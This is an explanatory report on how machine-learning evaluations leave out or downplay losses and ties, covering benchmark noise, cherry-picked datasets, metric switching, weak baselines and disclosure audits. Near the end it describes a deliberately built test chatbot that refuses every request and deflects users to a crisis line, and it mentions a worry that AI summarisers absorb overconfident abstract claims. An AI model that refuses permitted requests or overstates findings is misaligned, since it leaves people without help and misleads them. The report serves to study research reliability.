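# Selective reporting of negative and neutral results in machine-learning evaluations

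## What are negative and neutral results, and when is reporting selective?

Selective reporting means choosing which results to show, or how prominently to show them, based on how they came out. In machine learning, it mostly concerns evaluations, the tests that researchers and companies run to find out whether a new method or model improves on existing ones. Authors usually present the tests on which the new method or model did well, and readers often can't tell whether there were others on which it tied or lost. Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have studied selective reporting for decades.

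### How a comparison works

Researchers who propose a new method have to show that it beats a baseline, which is an existing method or model. They run both on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is typically the percentage of tasks that the model gets right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses three popular benchmarks in a worked example: MATH for mathematical reasoning, HumanEval for writing Python code, and MGSM for grade-school mathematics in several languages.

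Chance affects a method's score before testing begins. Training software draws random numbers to set a network's starting values and shuffle its training data, and a number called the seed determines those draws. The same method gets a different score with a different seed, so careful researchers train several times and report the average and spread. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych in which changing only the seed could produce statistically significant differences in the performance of leading methods.

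The scores then go into a results table. The invented example below includes two columns that authors often leave out. They show the number of test items and z, the size of the gap between the two scores relative to the gap that chance would typically produce.

| Benchmark | Test items | Baseline | New method | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 61.0% | 65.0% | +2.6 | positive |
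| B | 300 | 70.0% | 73.0% | +0.8 | neutral |
| C | 1,000 | 82.0% | 81.5% | −0.3 | neutral |
| D | 1,500 | 55.0% | 50.0% | −2.7 | negative |

A negative result is an evaluation in which the new method does worse than the baseline, as on D. A neutral result is one in which the difference between them is too small to distinguish from chance. The result on C is neutral, with the new method half a point behind. The result on B is also neutral, even though the new method is three points ahead and many authors would put its score in bold.

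### Why three points can mean nothing

On benchmark B the new method answered 219 of 300 questions correctly and the baseline 210. Those questions are a sample of all the similar questions that could have been written, and a different 300 would have given somewhat different scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the usual calculation, which starts from the standard error, the typical size of that variation. For a score p on N items marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 2.6 percentage points for each method here. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 3.7 points. Dividing the three-point gap by 3.7 gives a z of 0.8.

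Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when z is above about 2 or below about −2. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in twenty, and a gap of three points or more on a test this small would occur about four times in ten. The benchmark would need about 1,700 items for a three-point gap to be statistically significant.

Comparing the two methods question by question takes less work than writing 1,400 more questions. Both answered the same 300, so an analyst can ignore the questions on which they agree. Suppose they disagree on 45, with the new method right on 27 and the baseline right on 18. Then z rises to about 1.3, which is still short of significance. If they disagree on only 15, split 12 to 3, the same nine-question lead gives a z of about 2.3 and starts to look like a real difference. A reader can't tell these cases apart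 from a results table that gives only the two percentages.

The simple formula understates the noise when questions share a reading passage or are translations of one another, because such questions carry less information than their number implies. Each extra comparison also adds another chance of a fluke. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which can be compared in six pairs. If each pair has a 5% risk of a false "win", the chance of at least one is about 26% if the six tests are independent, and was about 19% in the paper's simulation. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, re-examines a public comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

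A neutral result is weak evidence both for and against a difference between two methods. It does not show that they are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

### A formal definition, and its limits

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, define positive and negative results in terms of hypothesis testing. Their null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A positive result rejects that hypothesis, and a negative result is any result that fails to reject it.

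The definition is one-sided, so a tie and a heavy defeat both count as negative, as would B, C and D in the table above. This makes little difference to Karl and colleagues' argument that conferences should publish more failures, but it matters when judging what a reader would have learned from a missing result. A clear loss is evidence against the method, while a tie on 300 items is almost no evidence. This report therefore uses "negative" more narrowly, to mean a loss, and "neutral" to mean a difference that chance could explain.

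Their second distinction is between a new method that does not beat the best existing ones and an established method that performs worse than people expected, for instance when someone repeats the original experiment or finds a situation in which the method breaks down. Karl and colleagues think the second kind of failure is better regarded and published more often. Nobody was relying on the new method, so its failure does not have the same audience. As an example of the second kind, they cite a 1994 paper in which Bengio and co-authors described how the training signal fades away in recurrent neural networks, a type of network that processes sequences. That finding led to a widely used replacement design.

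Not every failure is worth reporting. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) distinguishes experiments that failed because the approach was flawed, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Machine learning probably produces many of these ambiguous cases, because a new method can underperform due to a bad idea, a programming mistake, or poorly tuned settings. Lee calls the scheme preliminary and has not tested it, but it explains why readers can learn little from a report that says only that a method was tried and lost.

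### Publication bias, outcome reporting bias and spin

Unfavourable results can go unreported at different levels. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a narrative review, distinguishes the study level from the outcome level, where an outcome is a single thing the researchers measured.

Publication bias occurs when whole studies go unpublished because their results were unfavourable. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, examined 43 journal articles that introduced new methods for classifying data and found none in which the new method did worse than existing ones. Some articles reported that the new method only matched existing ones, often adding that it was faster or needed less computation, which is another reason to distinguish ties from losses. The count alone doesn't show whether studies in which the new method lost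 went unpublished, or whether researchers kept adjusting the method and the tests until it stopped losing.

Outcome reporting bias occurs when researchers publish a study but omit, change or play down unfavourable outcomes. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 62 studies that used machine learning to predict the course or risk of cancer. One of these studies specified four models in its methods section but reported only the one its researchers considered "most robust".

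Spin keeps a result in the paper but words it to sound more favourable than the numbers justify. One cancer study in the same review concluded that a neural network "outperforms" logistic regression, an older statistical method. That conclusion was based on discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk. It took no account of calibration, which is whether a predicted risk of 20% means that about 20 in 100 such patients have the outcome. If ten percentage points were added to every prediction of a well-calibrated model, the ranking would stay the same, but the model would overstate every patient's risk. Dhiman and colleagues quote a definition of spin as a way to distort science reporting "without actually lying", and they note that it need not be deliberate.

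These categories overlap. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, treat all three as forms of "reporting bias". They reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, and found some whose authors compared their method with a strong baseline in the main text and a weaker one in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim class this as outcome reporting bias because the authors switched the outcome they highlighted, but it could equally be called spin.

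### From the file drawer to deep learning

The best-known image of selective reporting, the file drawer, comes from psychology. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme possibility in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck, and file drawers contain the other 95%, which found nothing. If researchers run a hundred studies of effects that do not exist, about five will come out "significant" under the conventional one-in-twenty threshold. If only those five are published, every published study on the subject will report an effect that does not exist.

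Rosenthal traced the suspicion in print back to 1959. His new contribution was a way to put a bound on the damage. The combined score is the sum of the published studies' z values, T, divided by the square root of the number of those studies, k. Hidden studies with an average z of zero leave T unchanged but increase the number of studies, which lowers the combined score. On a one-sided test at the 5% level, the combined result stops being significant once there are more than about T²/2.7 − k hidden studies. Ten published studies with an average z of 2 would still give a significant combined result with nearly 140 hidden ones. The method needs a z for each study, but machine-learning papers have largely reported scores without error bars, a practice *evalci* criticizes.

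Warnings about computational research came some thirty years later. In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics research*, Boulesteix (2010) argued that people who develop statistical and machine-learning methods fish for lower error rates much as medical researchers fish for significant results. She imagines ten teams who independently try the same promising method, which is in fact no better than the existing ones. Eight find this out and publish nothing. The ninth happens to use a dataset on which the method wins, and publishes. The tenth keeps altering the method until it wins on the data at hand, and publishes too. The literature then contains two papers in favour of the method and none against. Boulesteix admits that the story is probably a caricature. According to Karl and colleagues, the first formal treatment of publication bias in such research followed in 2015. It specified that bias exists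 when, among equally sensible methods that researchers have tested equally well, the successful ones are more likely to be published, so rejecting a badly designed study that also happened to fail is not bias.

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, applied the idea to the choice of datasets. Authors have to show a significant improvement, so they have a motive to pick datasets that suit their algorithm, and this selection can distort the results more when they report fewer datasets. Gencoglu and colleagues (2019) titled a section of their paper on deep learning "Chronic Allergy to Negative Results". They linked this aversion to what they call "grad student descent", a pun on the standard training algorithm, gradient descent. Students try one modification after another, keep whatever raises the score, and supply an explanation at the end. Because they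 recorded no hypothesis at the start, no particular experiment counts as having failed, and they don't feel obliged to report any negative results.

### What does not count as selective reporting

Selective reporting presents real experimental scores. This makes it easiest to distinguish from fabrication, in which no experiment produced the reported scores.

Training on test data is harder to separate from selective reporting. Developers let a model learn, on purpose or by accident, from the questions they will later use to grade it, and its score then overstates what it can do on new ones. Selection can have a similar effect, though more slowly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, gives the example of someone who runs many methods on the test set and reports only one that performs well. None of the methods trained on the test questions,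 but the person used the answers to choose among them. If every run is disclosed, a reader can allow for the selection, but disclosure can't correct the score of a model that has memorised the test.

Some omissions are ordinary editing. Boulesteix and colleagues remark that publishing every failed idea would be impossible and also uninteresting. Boulesteix had earlier proposed that authors may leave out a kind of data on which they expect their method to do badly, provided they state openly that the method is not meant for it. They mislead if they advertise a method as general and test it only where it does well. McGreivy and Hakim emphasize timing, arguing that researchers' freedom to choose becomes a problem when they choose after the results are in.

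Both tests require knowledge that outsiders seldom have. In one of the cancer studies, the authors planned five algorithms and reported two. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, caution that a mismatch between plan and publication does not prove bias by itself. Much depends on when researchers made the change, why, and whether they disclosed it. The mismatch in the cancer study was visible only because the methods section recorded the plan. None of the 62 studies had an available protocol, the separate document in which researchers write down their analysis beforehand, so if authors had trimmed the methods section to match the results, readers would have had no original plan to check against.

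Selective reporting is hard to see because every published number can be true. If we delete rows C and D from the invented table, the new method wins on both remaining benchmarks by an average of 3.5 points, though its average lead over all four was less than half a point. Anyone who repeats the two remaining tests with the same models and questions will get the same scores.

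## Where do unfavourable results go in a paper, and why do readers miss them?

Authors can write several different papers from one set of honest results. In this invented example, they compare a new method with a baseline on eight benchmarks. The table shows the new method's lead or deficit in percentage points. Chance alone could move each figure by about one point either way.

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
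|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +4.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| Result | gain | gain | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | loss | loss |

The average difference is +0.2 points. Averaging eight independent results reduces the noise to about a third of a point (1/√8 ≈ 0.35), so the average is neutral too. A plain summary is that the method helps on two benchmarks, hurts on two, and makes no detectable difference overall.

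*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 practices that can make a model's reported performance partly spurious, including most of the ways to avoid reporting an unfavourable result. The main families are contamination (test material leaks into the model), cherry-picking (choosing among runs and settings) and misreporting. Leech and colleagues use "hacking" for picking favourable settings after seeing the results, and "nerfing" for handicapping the baseline, for instance by tuning it less. They think half of the ten cherry-picking practices could plausibly happen by accident. The catalogue includes many real cases but does not estimate how common any practice is.

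### Choosing which benchmarks to show

The easiest way to leave unfavourable results out of an abstract is to add the words "up to". The authors write that their method improves accuracy by "up to 4.0 points", which is true of benchmark 1 and would still be true if the method had lowered accuracy on the other seven.

Suppose researchers test a method on eight benchmarks but have room for only four in the main results table. They choose benchmarks 1 to 4, where the method gains an average of 1.4 points, and put benchmarks 5 to 8, where it loses an average of 1.0 points, in an appendix. The paper reports all eight results, but someone who looks only at the main table will see no losses. Leech and colleagues regard this as a subtler form of cherry-picking.

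If the authors also leave out the appendix, they have selected a subset of the results without saying so. Even if they drop only the two losses instead of cutting to four benchmarks, the average rises from +0.2 to +0.9, and a paper with six benchmarks still looks thorough.

Researchers who classify time series (sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats) share a large public collection of datasets called the UCR archive. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) quotes one paper that used 22 of the datasets and another that used 48 of 85, both without justifying the choice. To show what selection can do, it takes a deliberately vacuous method and picks twenty datasets on which that method beats the standard baseline. It does not claim that everyone who reports a subset is cheating, because an outsider can't tell whether the datasets were chosen before the results were known.

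In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of datasets can favour a method in a field where papers typically use three to six. They ran 13 forecasting methods on a range of public datasets, then looked for the subset that made each method look best. With four datasets, they could make six of the 13 methods (46%) rank first and ten (77%) rank in the top three. With six datasets, they could still place 77% in the top three. These figures show what deliberate selection could achieve and are not evidence that researchers did it.

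Authors can select which questions to count within a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the baseline answers 600 correctly and the new method 587. If the authors exclude 23 questions that only the baseline got right, the baseline scores 59.1% and the new method 60.1%, which turns a 1.3-point loss into a 1.0-point gain.

Excluding questions can be legitimate, however. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A note explains that OpenAI omitted 23 problems because their solutions did not pass reliably on its infrastructure. Because OpenAI disclosed the number, readers can work out the range of possible scores on the full set. GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 problems and 76% if it had solved them all. The research group Epoch AI left out 16 problems in its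 own tests, and its page on them, *SWE-bench Verified*, says such exclusions were fairly common among developers. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has since stopped using the benchmark because of growing contamination.

### Averaging the losses away

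In the example, reporting only the average difference of +0.2 hides both losses, even though the average includes all eight results. The average is positive only because of benchmark 1, and over the other seven it is −0.3.

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, proposes three checks on a model that has the better average:

- It should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
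- Its average lead should be more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences.
- Reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

The invented method fails all three checks. It leads on three of eight benchmarks, its 0.2-point lead is about a tenth of the 1.9-point standard deviation, and removing a single benchmark reverses the ranking.

Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. The model with the better average failed at least one check in 39% of pairs on a broad test of knowledge, the lowest share, and in 75% on a forecasting benchmark, the highest. The share was above half on six of the ten leaderboards. Oh used published task scores, so nothing had been concealed, but a reader who sees only the average can't assume that the leader wins on most tasks.

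Adding more tasks may not help. On the knowledge test, the failure rate stayed about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57. Oh accepts that an engineer may need only an average to choose a model, and objects mainly to authors who call such a result "state of the art". At major conferences, that claim often appears in more than 30% of abstracts.

An average score can hide a large drop in one of its components. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score chatbots' emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each out of ten. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to its successor GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. In another subset of the data, the advice score fell by 2.19 points while the average rose by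 0.13.

### Changing the metric

The invented paper can also keep all eight benchmarks and change how it measures improvement. Suppose the baseline scores 90% on benchmark 1 and 50% on each of the others. On benchmark 1, the new method cuts the error rate from 10% to 6%, a 40% reduction. On the other seven, the number of errors rises by an average of 0.7%. Averaging the eight percentage changes gives a 4.4% reduction in errors. Counting all the errors together gives a reduction of only 0.4%, if the benchmarks are the same size. The paper can therefore report an improvement about ten times as large from the same answers. Leech and colleagues list this kind of averaging as the "misarithmetic mean".

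A different metric can also change the winner. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, rescored the entries to a 2020 translation contest. One Japanese-to-English system led by 1.1 points on BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. Another system was marginally ahead on chrF, which compares character sequences, and human judges had also ranked that system first. Authors who calculated both scores could publish whichever favoured their system.

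Researchers have similar freedom in how they run a test. Leech and colleagues point out that Google launched its Gemini model with a grade-school mathematics score based on a majority vote over 32 attempts, and compared it with a GPT-4 score that used no such vote. The software that runs the test also affects the score. Llama-65B, a model from Meta, scored about 30% lower on the knowledge test MMLU with one evaluation program than with others, because of small differences in how the programs formatted the questions.

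### Lucky runs and weak baselines

The authors can also rerun the new method until they get a good result. Suppose its score varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of ten runs will be about 0.8 points above the method's average. If the authors report the best of ten runs on every benchmark but run the baseline only once, the average difference rises from +0.2 to about +1.0. Leech and colleagues call this a "golden seed". They cite a spurious gain of 1.82% in image recognition from the best of 10,000 seeds.

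Authors can also choose which baseline to mention in the abstract. Suppose they also tested an older method that does three points worse, on average, than the baseline in the table. The abstract reports an average gain of 3.2 points over the older method, which it calls "a standard baseline", and the body gives both comparisons. Some of the fluid-flow papers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed did this.

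Some authors never show the stronger baseline. According to Leech and colleagues, when Anthropic launched Claude 3, it compared the model with GPT-4, although the more powerful GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Others choose the right baseline but report too low a score for it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards, to improve reasoning. In most of them, the reported score for the model before this training was well below the score from its developer or from standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the authors reported a gain, possibly unaware that the trained model did worse than the original model did when correctly evaluated.

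### Why readers miss the losses

Most readers start with the abstract and the main table, and many stop there. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts also tend to state the main result more strongly than discussions do. Thelwall (2026) found this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* by having a language model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their articles. Thelwall worries that AI systems that summarise research from abstracts will pick up the same overconfidence. The ratings measure only the strength of the wording, so they can't show whether the abstract or the discussion fitted the data better.

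In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences, and had eight language models score how far each claim went beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. On a sample of 30 claims, the scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human raters. James and colleagues observe that claims are rarely false outright but often go further than the evidence supports. However, the collection can't show how common overstatement is in the field, because they built it to train a detector and included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same score.

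Later authors then copy the published figures. Marie and colleagues read 769 machine-translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Papers from before 2015 rarely compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, but nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 did. If later researchers copy the main table of the invented paper, they will repeat its results on benchmarks 1 to 4 and leave out those on 5 to 8, which are in the appendix. Copied scores also may not be comparable. Marie and colleagues scored the same translations from one system after preparing the text in several common ways, and the BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8.

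A reader who suspects that a paper omits results has little to check it against. Medical researchers enter clinical trials in public registers before the trials start, but machine learning has no general register of evaluations. An empty cell in a results table could mean that the authors never ran the test, or that they ran it and left out a result they disliked.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes an attempt to correct for such gaps using scores from Papers with Code, a public database of machine-learning results. It used a technique from economics for data that are missing for a reason. The technique works well only with data on a factor that affects whether authors report a result but not how good the result is, and the database had no such data. Eight of the 13 estimates ran to their mathematical limit, a sign that the method had failed. The other five differed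 even in the direction of the bias. The estimate for one pair of image datasets suggested that authors reported their better results (a correlation of +0.87), while the estimate for machine translation suggested the opposite (−0.90).

Missing figures don't prove that authors are hiding bad results. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,122 comparisons, drawn from scientific papers, between an AI method and the existing method it might replace. Authors gave figures for computing cost about as often when the AI method won as when it tied or lost (p = 0.81). This is some evidence against a general habit of hiding bad news, but it doesn't rule out that some authors left out computing costs because they were high.

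### Two audits of what papers disclose

Two 2026 audits measured how much a reader could learn about how researchers ran their evaluations. Neither counted hidden unfavourable results, but both show how hard it would be for a reader to find them.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps), and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite.

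They then scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of these test AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and four are older question-and-answer or coding tests. For each paper, one auditor checked five things: the exact benchmark and subset, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The auditor scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1, skipping any that did not apply. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the older ones. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, and only three of the twelve papers fully broke down failures by type.

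One recurring problem was "silent subsetting", in which researchers report a score for a benchmark without saying that they ran only part of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think the usual reason is money. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running a benchmark of that kind can cost thousands of dollars per model. They consider it reasonable to use a subset as long as researchers disclose it.

The audit found omissions but no false statements. It also stresses that a careful experiment can score badly if its write-up leaves out details. Because one auditor scored only twelve papers, the averages are weak evidence about the wider literature. The auditor scored two of the papers from their abstracts and code repositories because the full text would not load in the format used.

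The other, larger audit, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), looked at papers that use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Anand fixed five search queries in advance, found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, and drew a random sample of 320. An AI model could code 312 of these, of which 227 compared systems using an AI judge. The model had to quote the passage that supported each answer or record that the paper did not state the answer.

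| What the paper discloses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the AI judge | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the authors repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| A control for the order of the answers | 15.9% |

Anand's text bases these rates on 227 papers, which fits the percentages, although the table's caption gives 92. As a check, a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the AI model's answers. The person and the model agreed on 88% of the codes overall, and on whether the authors had repeated the evaluation in 29 of the 30 papers. They agreed less well on uncertainty and on the judge's version, so those figures are less reliable.

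The last row of the table matters because AI judges tend to favour the answer that comes first. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, while the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points. Authors could therefore try both orders and choose the favourable one, or try only one and win or lose by chance. Readers of most papers could not tell whether either had happened.

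About a third of the 227 papers left out the judge, the number of test items, or both, which Anand treats as the minimum for estimating the noise in a result. Papers that gave both were somewhat more likely to report an improvement larger than Anand's estimate of the noise (14 of 35, against 6 of 25 for the rest). That gap could be due to chance, so it does not show that authors who disclose less have weaker results.

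### When is an appendix disclosure?

Authors have some good reasons to move results out of the main text. Conferences limit the length of papers, and eight benchmarks with several baselines and error bars can fill a page. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests page limits as a factor that might help correct for missing results, because they affect what authors report without affecting how well a method works.

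But a page limit only explains why the full table is in an appendix. The main text of the invented paper could still include one line, "The method loses on two of eight benchmarks (Appendix D)", so that readers know there are losses and where to find them. Without that line, the appendix would mostly help readers who already suspected a problem.

Leech and colleagues doubt that readers could make sense of a full report of everything researchers did, since supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages. They raise this doubt in response to the argument that full reporting would make nearly all questionable practices harmless.

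Huang and colleagues, who found the drop in GPT-5's advice score, devote an appendix to their own negative results and argue that leaving them out would be "selection bias by silence". The appendix begins more than 100 pages into the document, but some of its contents also appear in the main text, such as the number of predictions that came true.

The appendix covers four cases, and three of them are useful disclosures. In one, two AI judges agreed perfectly on the 20 most disputed conversations after the team rewrote a scoring rule. The team found this suspicious and repeated every judgement five times, after which the judges no longer agreed perfectly on one conversation. In another, the team compared the system's scores with ratings from the people who had given the support in a set of real conversations. The correlation was 0.62 for the conversations that the judges scored highest but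 0.12 for the lowest-scoring group, which had only ten conversations.

The third disclosure changed a result. The team had predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network at a time, would do worse than ordinary models of similar active size. At first the mixture models won 24 comparisons and lost none. Then the team found that some of the smaller models' replies included their private reasoning, which lowered their scores. After the team removed the affected conversations, the largest ordinary model beat its mixture counterpart on four qualities and tied on the other five. The team now treats the question as exploratory.

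Huang and colleagues tested their scoring system by predicting how it would rank chatbots with deliberately exaggerated habits. Three of the 16 predictions failed, all about a chatbot that refused every request and referred the user to a crisis line. The team had expected it to score well on safety and on holding back advice, but it got about 2 out of 10 on each. In the appendix, they present these failures as evidence for the scoring system, arguing that it correctly distinguished warm restraint from cold deflection. This argument has some merit, because the scoring instructions did give the lowest safety mark to a referral so quick that it came across as deflection. But the team chose the predictions themselves, and if both failed and successful predictions count in the system's favour, almost no result could have counted against it.

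## How often are unfavourable results left out?

Nobody can count unreported results directly, so every estimate of how many are missing has to be inferred from what was reported. A high share of wins is only weak evidence of selective reporting, because good methods do outperform others. Stronger evidence comes from finding papers whose authors must have known that their method performed worse than an alternative, and checking how many of them reported it. McGreivy and Hakim found such papers in their own field, machine learning for fluid simulation, and their study is probably the most direct measurement available.

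### Wins and losses in fluid simulation

Engineers simulate the flow of air, water or plasma by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure vary over space and time. Standard solvers typically divide space into a grid and calculate the flow cell by cell. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Neural-network solvers can be unstable and lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, so their main appeal is speed.

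McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve one of these equations and compared its speed or the amount of computation it needed with that of a standard solver. They searched the work of 258 researchers and the papers citing two prominent studies, listed 358 candidates and kept 82. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard solver, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

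These numbers would not be suspicious if networks were faster nearly every time, so McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 wins against two rules. Authors should compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any solver runs faster on a coarser grid. They should also choose a standard solver that is efficient for the equation. In 60 papers (79%) the authors broke at least one rule, in two they may have done so, and the other 14 comparisons seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also emailed each paper's authors to invite corrections. They received 15 replies, including six from authors who disagreed with their verdict, and changed seven entries.

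McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the studies, mostly highly cited ones, with a stronger baseline, and the standard solver did better in seven. The most cited paper in the review introduced a network called the Fourier neural operator and described it as up to a thousand times faster than a standard solver. The network took 0.005 seconds and the solver 2.2 seconds, but the solver ran on a 256 by 256 grid, while the network's data had been thinned to 64 by 64. When McGreivy and Hakim used another kind of solver on a 7 by 7 grid, the network's advantage fell to a factor of seven, even though the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop. Another well-known network, reported to be 24 times faster than a solver, was 10 times slower when compared with the stronger baseline.

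Weak baselines reduce the number of losses in the literature without anyone hiding a result, because authors who never run the strong solver never see the loss. The ten reruns were not a random sample, so the rate of seven in ten may not hold for all 76 papers. Even so, fair comparisons would almost certainly have produced more than four losses in 82.

Some authors reported results selectively, giving running times for only some equations, highlighting only the equation on which they had done best, or measuring performance in unusual ways that concealed an unfavourable result. McGreivy and Hakim's examples of outcome reporting bias come from 17 of the 82 papers, about a fifth. They did not set out to estimate a rate, and readers can detect selective reporting only when the text shows signs of it.

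Abstracts are even more one-sided. McGreivy and Hakim took 400 papers that cite one prominent study and kept the 232 whose abstracts mentioned favourable or unfavourable results. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only favourable results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only unfavourable ones. Lee cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers from several disciplines, in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. The comparison is loose, because the two studies defined a positive result differently and because McGreivy and Hakim's papers all cite a study that reported a success. Lee also cites figures from psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports.

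### Do authors mention speed when they have lost?

Too few of the 82 papers report an unfavourable result to show how researchers handle one. McGreivy and Hakim therefore used a natural experiment, which compares groups that already differ in the factor of interest.

McGreivy and Hakim needed papers whose authors knew that their method was slower than a standard solver. They chose papers on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), a popular method that usually takes hours or days to reach good accuracy, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. They collected 60 papers that applied PINNs to fluid equations and whose authors had run a standard solver themselves to check the accuracy, so these authors had seen both running times. PINNs were also widely known to be slow, and most of the 60 papers were about ways to make them faster.

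If authors reported speed regardless of which method won, the 60 PINN papers and the 76 papers that claimed a win should mention speed about equally often.

| | Authors claim to be faster or cheaper | PINN papers, slower |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 76 | 60 |
| Speed comparison in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
| Speed comparison anywhere | 76 (100%, by design) | 7 (12%) |

Part of the gap comes from how the two groups were selected. McGreivy and Hakim included a paper in the first column only if it compared speed or computational cost, not accuracy alone. The PINN papers did not have to meet this requirement.

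The list of candidates gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. McGreivy and Hakim rejected 276 of the 358 for various reasons. If all 276 had described a faster method but left speed out of the abstract, the share in the first column would fall from 80% to 17% (61 of 352), still twice the 8% for PINNs. This isn't a strict limit, because the search relied on titles and abstracts and could have missed papers that mentioned speed in neither.

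PINN researchers may also have not mentioned that their method was slow because everyone in the field already knew it. This explanation is less convincing for papers that set out to make PINNs faster, since their readers would want to know how slow the method still was. McGreivy and Hakim also set aside eight PINN papers that did claim to beat standard solvers, most often by ignoring the time the network took to train. So some PINN researchers do discuss speed when they think the comparison favours their method.

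The natural experiment is good evidence that researchers in this field mention speed far more often when it favours them, though the 72-point gap probably exaggerates the effect by an unknown amount. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and say that other factors they can't identify could contribute. They also limit their conclusions to calculating fluid flow from known starting conditions. Researchers who work backwards from measurements to causes may behave differently.

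### Quantum models and medical scans

Wins also outnumber losses in other fields. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) examined 55 papers on quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computers or simulations of them to learn from data. About 40% of the papers claimed that a quantum model beat an ordinary one. Only three found that it did not, and two of those blamed current hardware or promised better results in future. The search required "outperform" in the title or abstract, which favours positive results, but the team saw similar patterns when they searched for "better than" or "benchmark".

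Bowles and colleagues then tested 12 influential quantum models on 160 small datasets, and ordinary models did systematically better. They didn't rerun the experiments in the 55 papers, so they haven't refuted any particular claim. However, their result is hard to reconcile with a literature in which quantum models' wins over ordinary models outnumber their failures by about seven to one.

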